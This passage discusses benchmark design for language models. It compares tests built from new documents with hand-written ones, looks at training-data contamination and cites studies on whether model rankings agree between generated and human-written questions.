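Questions about new facts protect a test against answers learned in training better than new questions about old facts do. Without access to documents, GPT-5, whose training data ended in late 2024, correctly answered 48.4 per cent of IRB's questions from 2024 articles but only 30.4 per cent of those from 2025 articles. It may have answered some of the newer questions correctly because articles from 2025 can contain older facts. Hand-written tests rely instead on keeping some questions secret.

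### Whether the rankings agree

Many people use tests mainly to find out which model is better. If derived and hand-written tests ranked models in the same order, the narrower coverage of derived tests would matter less to them. No published study seems to have made this comparison for questions derived by rules. The closest evidence is about questions that language models wrote from documents.

*YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of parts of MMLU and compared the results of seven models. The average scores ranked the models in the same order as the original test, a rank correlation of 1. For individual subjects, the correlation was only 0.30. Agreement on the average is easier when the models differ widely in strength, and it doesn't show that a generated test can pick the best model for medicine or law.

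The choice of model used to write the questions also matters. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.753 with human-written questions when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the test. The model's questions were too easy, possibly because they were long and gave away too much. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports that, for systems that look up documents before answering, generated questions were usually more specific and technical than those from real users, which were often vague.

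Derived questions are more uniform than any of these, so the model rankings they produce could easily differ more. A tester could check this by giving a dozen models of similar strength both a derived test and a hand-written one in the same subject. The two answer keys should have similar error rates, since otherwise the errors in one key might cause a difference in ranking.
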